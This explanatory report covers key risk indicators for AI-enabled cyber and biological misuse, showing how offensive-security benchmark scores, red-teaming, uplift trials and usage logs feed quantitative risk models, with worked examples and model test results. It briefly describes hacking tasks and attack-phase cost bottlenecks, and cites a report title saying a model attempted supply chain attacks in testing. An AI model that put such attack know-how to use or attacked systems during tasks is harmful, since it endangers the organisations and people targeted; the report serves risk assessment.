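# Key risk indicators for AI-enabled harm: linking test results to the quantities in a risk model

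## Capability, risk and the indicators meant to connect them

A key risk indicator is a measurement used to track a risk that nobody can observe directly. Banks and chemical plants have used such indicators for years. Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), where the measurement is usually a test score and the risk is that people will use an AI system to do deliberate harm, chiefly through cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The difficult part is explaining how a change in the score relates to the harm, and an indicator is useful only if someone can do this.

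According to Huang in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved every puzzle on every trial of Cybench, a collection of 35 hacking puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic concluded that the test was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had the same problem, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had saturated its cyber tests, meaning that they solved nearly everything and the tests could no longer separate the best models.

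A perfect score is good evidence about a model, but it doesn't show how many criminals will use the model, whether competition puzzles resemble a hospital network, or how much a victim could lose. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review for governments, calls this an "evaluation gap". The report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, states that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also found substantial uncertainty about how much the real-world risk from weapons-related capabilities has risen, because there are practical barriers to making such a weapon.

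### Hazard, harm and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a source of risk, and a harm is the damage that results. A language model that can write working malicious software is a hazard, while a hospital suffers a harm when it cancels operations because an attacker has encrypted its records. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard on product safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. It also draws on Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described risk as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

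Risk therefore has units, such as dollars a year, deaths a year, or the chance of a loss above some level. A score of 60 per cent on a hacking test has no such unit, and more careful testing will not give it one. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and never as its output. AI companies' safety policies mostly tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a company that measures only capability cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough.

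A risk model describes how a harm comes about, as a series of steps and quantities that people can estimate and combine. Each quantity, such as the number of attackers or the chance of getting past a firewall, is a risk parameter. (These are unrelated to the parameters, or weights, inside a neural network.) The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Uplift is the change in a parameter that access to an AI system causes. People also use "uplift" for an individual's improvement on a task, as when a biology student completes more of a laboratory protocol with a chatbot than without one. Such an improvement is evidence about a risk parameter, but it may differ greatly from the change in the parameter itself.

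Touzet and colleagues point out that data are scarce even for the baseline, the scenario without AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build their baselines from historical attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and then have a specialist review each one. To test this review, they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. The test was small, with one reviewer and three planted errors, and it leaves open whether he would have caught subtler mistakes.

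Murray and colleagues define a key risk indicator for AI as a quantifiable measurement of an AI system's behaviour that can serve as indirect evidence for a parameter in the risk model. The main form of indicator at present is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score and compare AI systems. The evidence is indirect because a direct experiment would mean giving a new model to a thousand criminals, withholding it from a thousand similar ones and counting the victims.

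### Risk indicators in older industries

The term "key risk indicator" comes from operational risk management, the part of finance that deals with losses from fraud, failed systems and human error. A bank might count the payments that remain unreconciled at the end of each day, or track staff turnover in the team that settles trades. It compares each figure with an internal limit to check whether its exposure is within the level of risk it has chosen to accept. Financial firms normally keep between several hundred and a few thousand of these indicators, according to Risk.net's glossary entry *Key risk indicators (KRIs)*. According to the Institute of Operational Risk, line managers use them to look for changes in a particular process's exposure, while the board uses them to check whether the whole firm is inside its limits. In 2014, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards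 for bank supervision, reviewed how banks handled operational risk and found that they needed further guidance on several tools, including key risk indicators.

Process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, distinguishes between leading and lagging indicators. A lagging indicator records that a safeguard has already failed, such as the number of times a storage tank with an overfill alarm has overfilled. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that the activities which prevent accidents are still going on, such as the share of alarm tests that staff carried out on schedule. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends one of each for every critical control system. One reason it gives for not relying on failures alone is that the same fault may end in a minor leak or a catastrophe, so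 a plant with a clean record may simply have been lucky.

BP is the usual cautionary example. After the 2005 explosion at Texas City, a panel led by James Baker examined the company's American refineries and concluded that relying on lagging indicators had impaired BP's ability to detect deteriorating conditions. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, quotes this passage and argues that the panel sometimes confused when an indicator gives its signal with which hazard it concerns. One of the panel's main findings was about the hazard. It said that a company should not treat its personal safety record as a measure of its process safety, because a low number of slips and falls on a site is weak evidence about the chance of an explosion. A signal about the wrong hazard is no use however early it arrives, and many AI benchmarks have the same problem.

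A benchmark score is a leading indicator because it can be available before any harm occurs, often before the model's release, while a report of an attack in which criminals used AI is a lagging one. But HSE's leading indicators for process safety check that safeguards are working, whereas a benchmark measures the size of the hazard. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) fill this gap by pairing each key risk indicator with a "key control indicator", which measures how well a safeguard performs, such as the number of times a month that users get round a model's restrictions. They also want developers to watch external indicators, such as growing criminal use of language models or better software for running them. Few developers do so, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives ten of twelve companies 10 per cent or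 less for monitoring changes in risk outside their own models.

Banks and chemical plants also have records of past losses and incidents against which to check whether an indicator moves with the risk. AI has very few such records. Murray and colleagues concede that data on harm directly linked to AI are too sparse for them to validate their risk models properly. Linking an indicator to risk therefore requires an explicit model and a good deal of expert judgement.

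### Four quantities, multiplied

For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues start from a general formula in which risk is the frequency of some triggering event, times the probability that the rest of the sequence follows, times the harm at the end. They split the frequency into a number of attackers and a number of attempts by each, which gives four quantities:

*expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

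The chance of success is itself a product, because several things have to go right in order. For an attack with three steps:

*chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)*

The probability for step 2 applies only to attempts that succeeded at step 1, and the people behind them are probably more skilled than those who failed. A modeller who used the success rate of all attackers at step 2 would therefore tend to get too low an estimate.

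This example uses invented numbers to show how the quantities in a risk model combine. Suppose that 100 criminals each attack ten companies a year. An attack must first get into the company's network, and 25 per cent do. It must then spread from the first machine to one that holds valuable data, and 40 per cent of the attacks that got in do so. Finally, it must steal the data before anyone notices, and half of the remaining attacks succeed. The chance of success is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.05. A thousand attempts therefore produce an expected 50 successes, and if each causes $200,000 of harm, the expected annual harm is $10 million. The table adds two cases in which criminals get help from an AI model.

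| Invented case | Attempts per year | Entry | Spread | Theft | Successes | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | $10 million |
| AI improves entry | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 70 | $14 million |
| AI improves entry and doubles attempts | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 140 | $28 million |

Now suppose that an analyst has one indicator for this AI model, its score on a hacking benchmark. The abilities behind a high score could plausibly make entry easier and also automate enough of the work for each criminal to attack twenty companies a year instead of ten. If the analyst connects the score to entry alone, the estimated increase in harm is $4 million. If she also connects it to the number of attempts, the increase is $18 million. An analyst may therefore have to connect one indicator to several parameters, with a separate estimate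 for each. Any parameter she forgets to connect stays at its baseline value.

Murray and colleagues name the different routes in their cyber models. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success, and volume uplift is a larger number of attacks. Target uplift is the ability to attack bigger, richer or better-defended victims, which one would expect to affect mainly the damage per successful attack. Across nine models of cyber-attack, they found that all four quantities contributed and none played the key role.

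Adding ten percentage points to a step's probability of success raises expected harm more at a hard step than at an easy one. At entry it raised expected harm by 40 per cent, while at theft, from 0.5 to 0.6, it would raise it by only 20 per cent. Probabilities also cannot exceed 1. If AI made entry certain, the expected harm in the example would quadruple to $40 million, and certainty at all three steps would take it to $200 million. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage have no such built-in limit. In their cyber work, Murray and colleagues do not ask experts about uplift for any probability whose baseline is already above 85 per cent, since so little could change. They expect that, at first, the unbounded quantities will most need better estimates.

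Multiplying averages also assumes that the quantities are uncorrelated. Suppose the 100 criminals in the example were 50 experts, who each make 16 attempts with a 9 per cent chance of success, and 50 novices, who each make four attempts with a 1 per cent chance. The average criminal would still make ten attempts, and the average of the two success rates would still be 5 per cent. But the expected number of successes would be 74 (72 by experts and two by novices), compared with 50 from multiplying the averages. Murray and colleagues remove some of this error by fixing the type of attacker and target within each model. They acknowledge leaving out at least one such correlation: more people will presumably attempt an attack as its chance of success rises.

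An expected value does not show how losses are distributed. Fifty thefts a year of $200,000 each and a 1% annual chance of a single $1 billion disaster both have an expected loss of $10 million a year, but few regulators would treat them alike. Murray and colleagues therefore aim to estimate the probability that losses will exceed a given amount, using networks of linked events and repeated random sampling. They acknowledge that their method probably understates the total when rare, enormous losses dominate, and they would model those losses separately.

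### Why modellers take the risk apart

If a panel of experts were asked directly how much damage a new AI model will do, their answer would combine guesses about criminals, network defences and victims' losses, and two experts who disagreed couldn't tell which guesses they disagreed on. Nuclear engineers faced a similar difficulty. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined event trees, which run forward from an initial failure through its possible consequences, with fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its causes. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later was a cascade of equipment failures and human errors, a kind of sequence that the older method of checking a plant against a short list of prescribed accidents had struggled to predict. According to Touzet and colleagues, the accident did much to establish the study's probabilistic approach.

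Misuse involves human choice, which strengthens the case for separate parameters. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) argues that the likelihood of misuse depends on the skills, resources and intentions of would-be attackers as well as on the AI system. It distinguishes whether a system can serve a malicious purpose at all, how well it does so, and whether anyone actually uses it that way. A benchmark helps measure how well a system performs but offers very little evidence about whether anyone will use it maliciously. The decision to count attackers and attempts separately follows the same reasoning. AI could draw new people into crime by making it look easy or lucrative, and it could help existing criminals work faster. A modeller would look for evidence of these two effects in quite different places.

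Explicit numbers also make a risk model easier to test. If the model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly losses hardly change, some part of it is wrong, and the modellers can go through the parameters to find out which. A warning that AI will "significantly" increase the risk is much harder to refute. Murray and colleagues reasonably emphasise this point, although the test only works if someone collects loss figures in the same way each year.

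Some safety engineers distrust such estimates altogether. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarine hulls watertight, certifies a boat only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. It excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. The same objection applies to AI risk models, because many of their central numbers are judgements. In the models' defence, engineers can test a hull at its specified pressure, but no comparable test exists for a wave of crime. Touzet and colleagues note that even submarine engineers use probabilities for new technology without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

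Cost can serve as the common unit instead of probability. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. They look for bottlenecks, which are steps that use at least a tenth of the attacker's total resources. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because cost combines time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another, but they acknowledge that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift.

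### How finely to divide a scenario

A modeller who splits a scenario into steps has to decide how finely to split it. Entry to a network could be represented by a single number or by a dozen, covering steps such as finding an employee's address, writing a convincing email and getting an attachment past the filter.

Dividing an attack into small steps makes its risk easier to estimate. An expert who gives one figure for a whole attack must weigh many considerations at once, which makes the estimate less accurate. Small steps are also easier to match to existing tests, because most benchmarks measure narrow abilities. For example, a test of finding software flaws is clearly relevant to the step of finding a flaw, but much less clearly to whether the whole attack succeeds. A detailed model also shows where the bottlenecks are, and therefore where a defence would help most or where further research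 would most reduce uncertainty.

However, a list of steps leaves things out. Suppose that the criminals in the invented example get in by deceptive email in 20 per cent of attacks, and that a second, independent route would work in 6.25 per cent. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.80 × 0.9375), or 0.25, as in the example. An expert who knows roughly how often break-ins succeed has counted both routes without listing either. A modeller who lists only email will put the chance of entry at 0.20, which lowers the expected harm from $10 million to $8 million even though the actual risk is the same. A catch-all term for unlisted routes would fix this, but Murray and colleagues state that they set theirs to zero for simplicity.

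Narrow questions can also lead experts to picture different attacks. One may estimate the spread step for a small firm's office network, while another estimates the theft step for data held by a cloud provider. The product of their estimates may not correspond to any attack that someone could carry out. Small errors in the estimates also compound. Ten steps with a probability of 0.90 each give an overall chance of about 35 per cent, while ten steps at 0.95 give about 60 per cent.

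As a working rule, Murray and colleagues keep dividing an attack into steps until a specialist can estimate each one and the model has a place for every distinct way AI might help. They leave out steps that an attack could do without, and steps that would fail only for reasons already counted earlier, since including these would count the same obstacle twice. Where data show how often a stage succeeds but not how, they keep the stage whole, because a recorded outcome is better than a set of guesses about mechanisms. Of the four quantities, they divide the chance of success most finely because it is the most complicated and the most informative about defences.

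Detailed risk models take a lot of work to build. A single model often contains tens of parameters, and most of them need an estimate at each of about five levels of AI capability. This can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and few people do. The lists of attackers, targets and methods that Murray and colleagues began with allow 560 combinations for cyber-attacks alone. Anyone who wants to cover a fair share of these combinations has to use coarser steps, model a small selection, or find a less labour-intensive source of estimates than human specialists.

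## Which measurements can serve as indicators

Benchmarks are currently the main indicators of AI misuse. To find out what a model could do for an attacker, testers can also let it act on its own in a simulated network, specialists can try to get harmful help from it, and researchers can measure how much better people perform with it than without it. Once the model is in use, researchers can also draw on reports of real attacks and records of what users ask for. The table compares these measurements for use in a risk model. Its last column matters because a company has to plan safeguards before it releases a model, and preferably before it trains one.

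| Measurement | What it observes | Cost | How fast it dates | Use for future models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A model's success on fixed tasks | High to build, low to run | When models solve nearly all of it | Yes, by asking what would follow if a model solved a given task |
| Simulated network | A model's success at a chain of attack steps | High to build, moderate to run | When models complete every attack | Yes, in the same way |
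| Expert red-teaming | The harmful help that specialists can get from a model | High for every model | With the next model | No |
| Human uplift trial | People's performance with and without a model | Very high for every model | With the next model | No |
| Incident reports | Attacks that someone detected and disclosed | Low | As attackers change their tools | Only by extending a trend |
| Usage logs | What people try to do with one company's models | Moderate, but few outsiders have access | As users change their habits | Only by extending a trend |

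Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks because they are cheap to run on each new model, whereas the results of red-teaming and uplift trials apply to one model and soon become obsolete. Benchmarks can also become obsolete quickly. According to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, models scored near zero on the company's hardest tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60 per cent by late autumn. Training data that contains the tasks or their solutions can also inflate scores.

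However, because the tasks stay fixed, an analyst can ask an expert how a criminal gang would fare with a model that could solve a certain task, even if no model can solve it yet. An uplift trial, by contrast, needs a model that people can already use.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, cover more of an attack than a single puzzle does. An AI agent, which is a model with software tools that works through many steps by itself, has to explore the network, move between machines and reach a target. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies two weaknesses in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): the simulations may have no defenders, and the results depend on the tools testers give the agent, which differ between developers. Simulations also saturate, and a version of Claude Mythos has already cleared all those the UK AI Security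 Institute set it.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They can follow up a surprising answer, which a fixed test cannot do, but their findings are often judgements that are hard to enter into a formula. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The exercises suggested that the model made researchers more productive but could not produce truly novel insights. This finding is useful, but it does not provide a probability for a risk model.

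Human uplift trials come closest to measuring the quantities in a risk model, but some would be impossible to run. Murray and colleagues give the example of a trial in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets.

The results of red-teaming and trials also depend on who takes part and what resources they have. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some describe potential attackers as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining these terms. The developer Magic more precisely describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Vague descriptions are a problem for risk modelling because each parameter applies to a particular kind of attacker. A trial with students provides evidence about novices but may reveal little about an established ransomware gang. Even automated tests involve assumptions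 about the attacker's resources, because giving a model a hundred tries at a task instead of five implies an attacker with more time and money.

Incident reports and usage logs cover real attackers, but records of AI-related incidents are still sparse, and Murray and colleagues add that past incidents do not necessarily show how a new model will behave. Reports also miss attacks that nobody detected or that the victim kept quiet. Usage logs can include failed and unfinished attempts. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who sends many queries in an hour about increasingly specific ways to exploit a flaw, where no single query would trigger a filter. Such a user is hard to distinguish from a security researcher, though, and each company sees only its own users. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can run the model on their own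 computers and leave no logs with the developer.

It would therefore make sense to use different measurements for different parameters. Benchmarks and simulated networks give the most direct evidence of the chance of success at each step, while logs are better evidence of how many people attempt attacks, and incident reports are better evidence of the damage those attacks do. Murray and colleagues agree that risk models should include such data as they become available. For now, they use benchmark scores for every parameter that AI might change, including the number of attackers, which no benchmark measures.

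### Choosing a benchmark

Murray and colleagues require a benchmark to be unsaturated, accepted by researchers and relevant to the parameter in question. They add three constraints for simplicity, which later work could relax: the scoring must not involve another AI system, the tasks must be realistic and self-contained, and it must be possible to rank them by difficulty.

A saturated benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best models, and it has no harder tasks left to support estimates about future models. Saturation reduces a benchmark's usefulness more than its validity, since a perfect score is still evidence of ability.

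Murray and colleagues judge a test's acceptance by signs such as citation counts and a place on influential leaderboards. These signs reflect quality only indirectly, and they favour older public tests, which are also the most likely to have leaked into training data. A well-made private test would fail this criterion but might be the better indicator.

Validity depends most on relevance. The tasks have to match what the attacker does in the scenario, and Murray and colleagues have specialists check this independently. If the tasks don't match, the score is evidence about some other risk, just as a refinery's low count of slips and falls is evidence about minor accidents rather than explosions.

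The rule against AI scoring is meant to keep results comparable. If a developer updates the language model that scores the answers, old and new scores no longer mean the same thing. Testers could avoid much of this problem by keeping one version of the model, so the rule is largely a convenience.

The preference for realistic, self-contained tasks is partly about convenience and partly about validity. Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks made of many small questions because an expert would have to combine dozens of answers to estimate a single parameter. A few substantial tasks are easier to reason about. Realism also affects what the score means, since picking the right answer to a question about malicious software is weak evidence of being able to write such software.

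Ranking the tasks is only a convenience. It lets the hardest task a model can solve represent its overall ability, assuming the model can also solve every easier task. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have to approximate if different models don't pass the tasks in the same order.

In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. They dropped most of the others because such benchmarks often consist of multiple-choice questions or rely on a language model for scoring. Those reasons do not obviously rule out CyberGym or CVE-Bench, which the Frontier Model Forum classes as practical tests and which also use real vulnerabilities. The Forum has a non-exhaustive list of nine cyber benchmarks that its member companies cite in their publications. Three companies cite Cybench, but BountyBench is not on the list, so it was probably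 chosen more for its realism than for wide acceptance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only a little over half of Cybench in late 2025, but the benchmark is now saturated.

### Competition puzzles and real software flaws

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, the exploitation of software flaws, and a miscellaneous category. In each task, the agent receives a short description and some files, and can type commands on a computer with hacking tools. It succeeds if it finds the flag, a secret string of characters, which a simple program can check. Anthropic used 35 of the tasks to test Mythos Preview.

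One task involves a login page that asks for one-time codes. One of the supplied files contains the username and password, and a programming error lets an attacker get past the code check by sending the wrong type of value. An agent has to notice both weaknesses and combine them. Zhang and colleagues divide each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password, so that testers can give partial credit to agents that cannot solve the task unaided. They also wrote a working solution for every task, because many competition puzzles turn out to be impossible to set up or solve after the competition.

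Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions so that the models of the time would be less likely to have seen the solutions. This protection weakens as developers train new models on newer data. Most of the puzzles also test a single skill, whereas a real attack may require several in succession.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 security flaws from 25 real software systems. The flaws come from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws, with rewards from $10 to $30,485. Each flaw is the basis for three tasks, making 120 in all. In a Detect task, the agent has to find a flaw without being told where to look. In an Exploit task, it receives a description of the flaw and has to attack it. In a Patch task, it has to repair the flaw without breaking the software.

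Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let logged-in users delete other people's projects because its code never checked whether they had permission. To score an attack on this flaw, a program runs it against the original software and a repaired copy. The attack counts if it works on the original and fails on the repaired copy. This method lets Zhang and colleagues score even the open-ended Detect tasks automatically, and it identifies the flaw that the agent used.

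Building the benchmark took a great deal of labour. The original bug reports often left out steps, so the researchers had to set up each system, reproduce the flaw, write a working attack and, where no official fix existed, write one. A benchmark may be cheap to run, but researchers have to repeat this work each time models saturate the old one.

The choice of task also matters. In the mid-2025 results, the best agent on Detect solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks, while the best on Exploit solved 67.5 per cent. Murray and colleagues took the Detect score as the state of the art, which suits an attacker who has to find flaws himself. But many criminals use flaws that others have already published, and the Exploit score seems more relevant for attackers like these. The dollar values are the rewards organisations paid for reports of flaws, and may be far from the damage an attacker could have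 done with the same flaws.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Cybench measures each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In the original 2024 tests, Zhang and colleagues found that no model could solve a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes without guidance, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. This is good evidence that tasks that are hard for people were also hard for AI, but the models solved only the easier tasks, so the results don't show whether first solve time ranks the harder ones correctly for AI.

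First solve time is a noisy measure. Murray and colleagues point out that a task may take a long time because it is tedious rather than because it requires much skill. First solve time also describes only the fastest team, which may have been unusually good at that kind of puzzle.

BountyBench has no equivalent. Murray and colleagues considered using the size of the reward but found that it did not always match the difficulty. Instead, they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by giving each task a difficulty score, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. They merged the four rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each task points for its position in each ranking.

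In an invented example with three tasks, the hardest task in each ranking gets two points, the next gets one and the easiest gets none.

| Task | By score | By human time | Easiest removed first | Hardest removed first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a digital signature | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Bypass a login check | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Find an exposed password | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

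The login check comes first in one ranking and last in another, and the totals put it in the middle. Merging the rankings evens out differences like this, but it cannot remove a mistake that all four share, which is a real possibility when one language model produces them all. Murray and colleagues therefore asked a cybersecurity expert to rank some of the tasks independently and compared the two orders. The totals also show only the order of the tasks, so forging the signature might be slightly harder than bypassing the login check or a hundred times harder.

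Experts cannot give separate estimates for all 40 tasks, so Murray and colleagues select about five from each benchmark. They take tasks at regular intervals along the ranking, then swap one for a neighbour if the neighbour covers a skill that the others do not.

### Matching benchmarks to parameters

For each parameter, Murray and colleagues choose the benchmark with the most tasks resembling what the attacker must do. In the cyber study, they generally use Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools. They use BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws or depend on how working business systems are set up.

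Each parameter is linked to only one benchmark. If each benchmark has five levels of ability, an expert using one benchmark gives five estimates for a parameter, while an expert using two would have to consider 25 combinations. Using one saves work but discards evidence when both benchmarks are relevant. Murray and colleagues suggest that later models could combine several scores into an estimate of an underlying ability and link that estimate to the parameter.

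Some steps have no suitable benchmark. The most important is social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords, opening malicious files or sending money. For these steps, experts have to guess how persuasive a model would be from its skill at breaking software, and the two skills may be largely unrelated. Developers do run phishing simulations, which test whether a model can talk a victim into a mistake, but someone has to play the victim. Human volunteers are expensive, and using an AI instead would conflict with the rule against AI scoring. The constraints that make benchmarks convenient may therefore be part of the reason for this gap. The gap is serious because Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of 2025 increased risk most in the scenario of phishing by low-skilled criminals.

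### Starting from the attack

Murray and colleagues have to use existing benchmarks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead start with real attacks. They identify the stages that require the most resources from attackers, then choose tests of how much an AI model reduces the resources needed.

They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks, along with data on past incidents, and selected seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. These include phishing, malicious software and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They then divided each attack into the seven phases of Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain. In these phases, an attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious code (weaponisation), delivers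 it, exploits a flaw, installs the code, controls it remotely and carries out the aim of the attack, such as stealing files.

Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated the direct expenses and the days of work that a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000, then identified the bottlenecks using their threshold of a tenth of the total.

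| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Remote control | 3 | 6% |
| Final actions | 5 | 18% |

On these averages, an AI model that made exploitation free would save the attacker 10 per cent of the original cost, while one that halved the cost of weaponisation would save 18 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and neglect reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to the network. The mismatch may be smaller than the table suggests, since some of the skills that hacking puzzles test, such as writing code to attack a flaw, also help with weaponisation.

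The figures come from a small sample of thirteen attacks, and for six of them only one expert made estimates, which a second expert reviewed. Leaving out the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 reduces the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500. The costs assume a skilled Google employee, and a novice might struggle most at quite different points. Studying past attacks cannot identify bottlenecks in attacks that nobody has yet found worth attempting, though Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their selection.

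Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges from a specialist company, Pattern Labs. The challenges are unpublished, so a model is less likely to have trained on the answers. Some require an agent to avoid security software or attack a small simulated network. Rodriguez and colleagues propose to measure the time a model saves, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They would then combine these measurements into a score for the change in cost.

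So far, the trial run mainly reports how many challenges a model solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at avoiding detection and similar tasks, but in only about 6 per cent of attempts at exploiting flaws. These results show where the model was relatively strong, but not how many days or dollars it would save an attacker. Someone still has to use judgement to estimate those savings from the results, as Murray and colleagues do for probabilities.

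The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar approach for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It says developers should test whether the model is significantly better than other available resources at tasks that hold attackers back, such as discovering unknown flaws, writing complex malicious software or gaining higher privileges within a system. The Forum advises against relying on a single test but says it is unclear which combination of evidence would be enough.

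How much one bottleneck matters depends on the risk model. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it helps with all the steps that limit that rate, provided that defenders do not benefit equally and more attacks do not provoke retaliation. On this view, help with one step has a limited effect, because attackers soon run into the next obstacle. Murray and colleagues use a multiplicative formula, in which doubling the chance of success at one step doubles the expected harm, even if every other step stays just as hard.

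## What a test score shows about attack ability

An analyst has to make two inferences to turn a benchmark score into a number for a risk model. The first is that the AI model has some ability, such as finding flaws in web applications. The second is that this ability would help criminals who use the model succeed more often against real organisations. Either inference can fail while the other holds. For example, a model may be excellent at finding flaws, but criminals who use it may still fail because the victim's security staff notice them within minutes.

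The first inference depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A hacking puzzle has poor construct validity for a model that has memorised the answer. The second inference depends on external validity, which is how well a result holds outside the test. A new, well-made puzzle still has poor external validity if real attacks mostly require other skills. The inference gap is the full difference between what a test measures and the real-world ability people take it to show.

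According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend computers, or for tracking how these abilities change.

### Which tests still separate the best models

Now that Cybench is saturated, developers have moved to harder tests, such as ExploitBench. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already scored 100 per cent on it. The UK AI Security Institute has its own set of 95 narrow cyber tasks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives four models' scores on the expert-level ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software.

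| Test | Result | Does it separate the best models? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles used | No |
| BountyBench, Detect tasks | 12.5% for the best agent of mid-2025 | It did in 2025, but the score is too old to judge by |
| ExploitBench | 100% for GPT-6 Astra | No |
| AI Security Institute, expert-level tasks | GPT-5.5 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4%, Opus 4.7 48.6% (spring 2026) | Only partly |
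| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed | Yes |

No model could complete any of the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. In another report, the institute gives Mythos Preview's success rate on expert-level tasks as 73 per cent. This differs by more than four points from the model's figure in the table, where GPT-5.5 leads it by less than three. The tasks therefore distinguish Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 from the two weaker models, but they can't show which of the two is better.

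Previously unknown flaws make good test material because nobody has published a solution that a model could have memorised, but they are less convenient as key risk indicators. Once the software's owners repair a flaw, testers need the old version to repeat the test. Nobody knows in advance how many flaws there are to find, or whether there are any, so an expert can't easily estimate what would follow if a model could solve the task.

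### Scores above and below a model's true ability

Leaked test data can inflate a model's score, and BountyBench is particularly exposed because some of its flaws have entries in public databases. In the Detect task, a model trained after a flaw was disclosed might recall the flaw instead of finding it. Testers can check for this by comparing the model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff, if the two groups are about equally hard.

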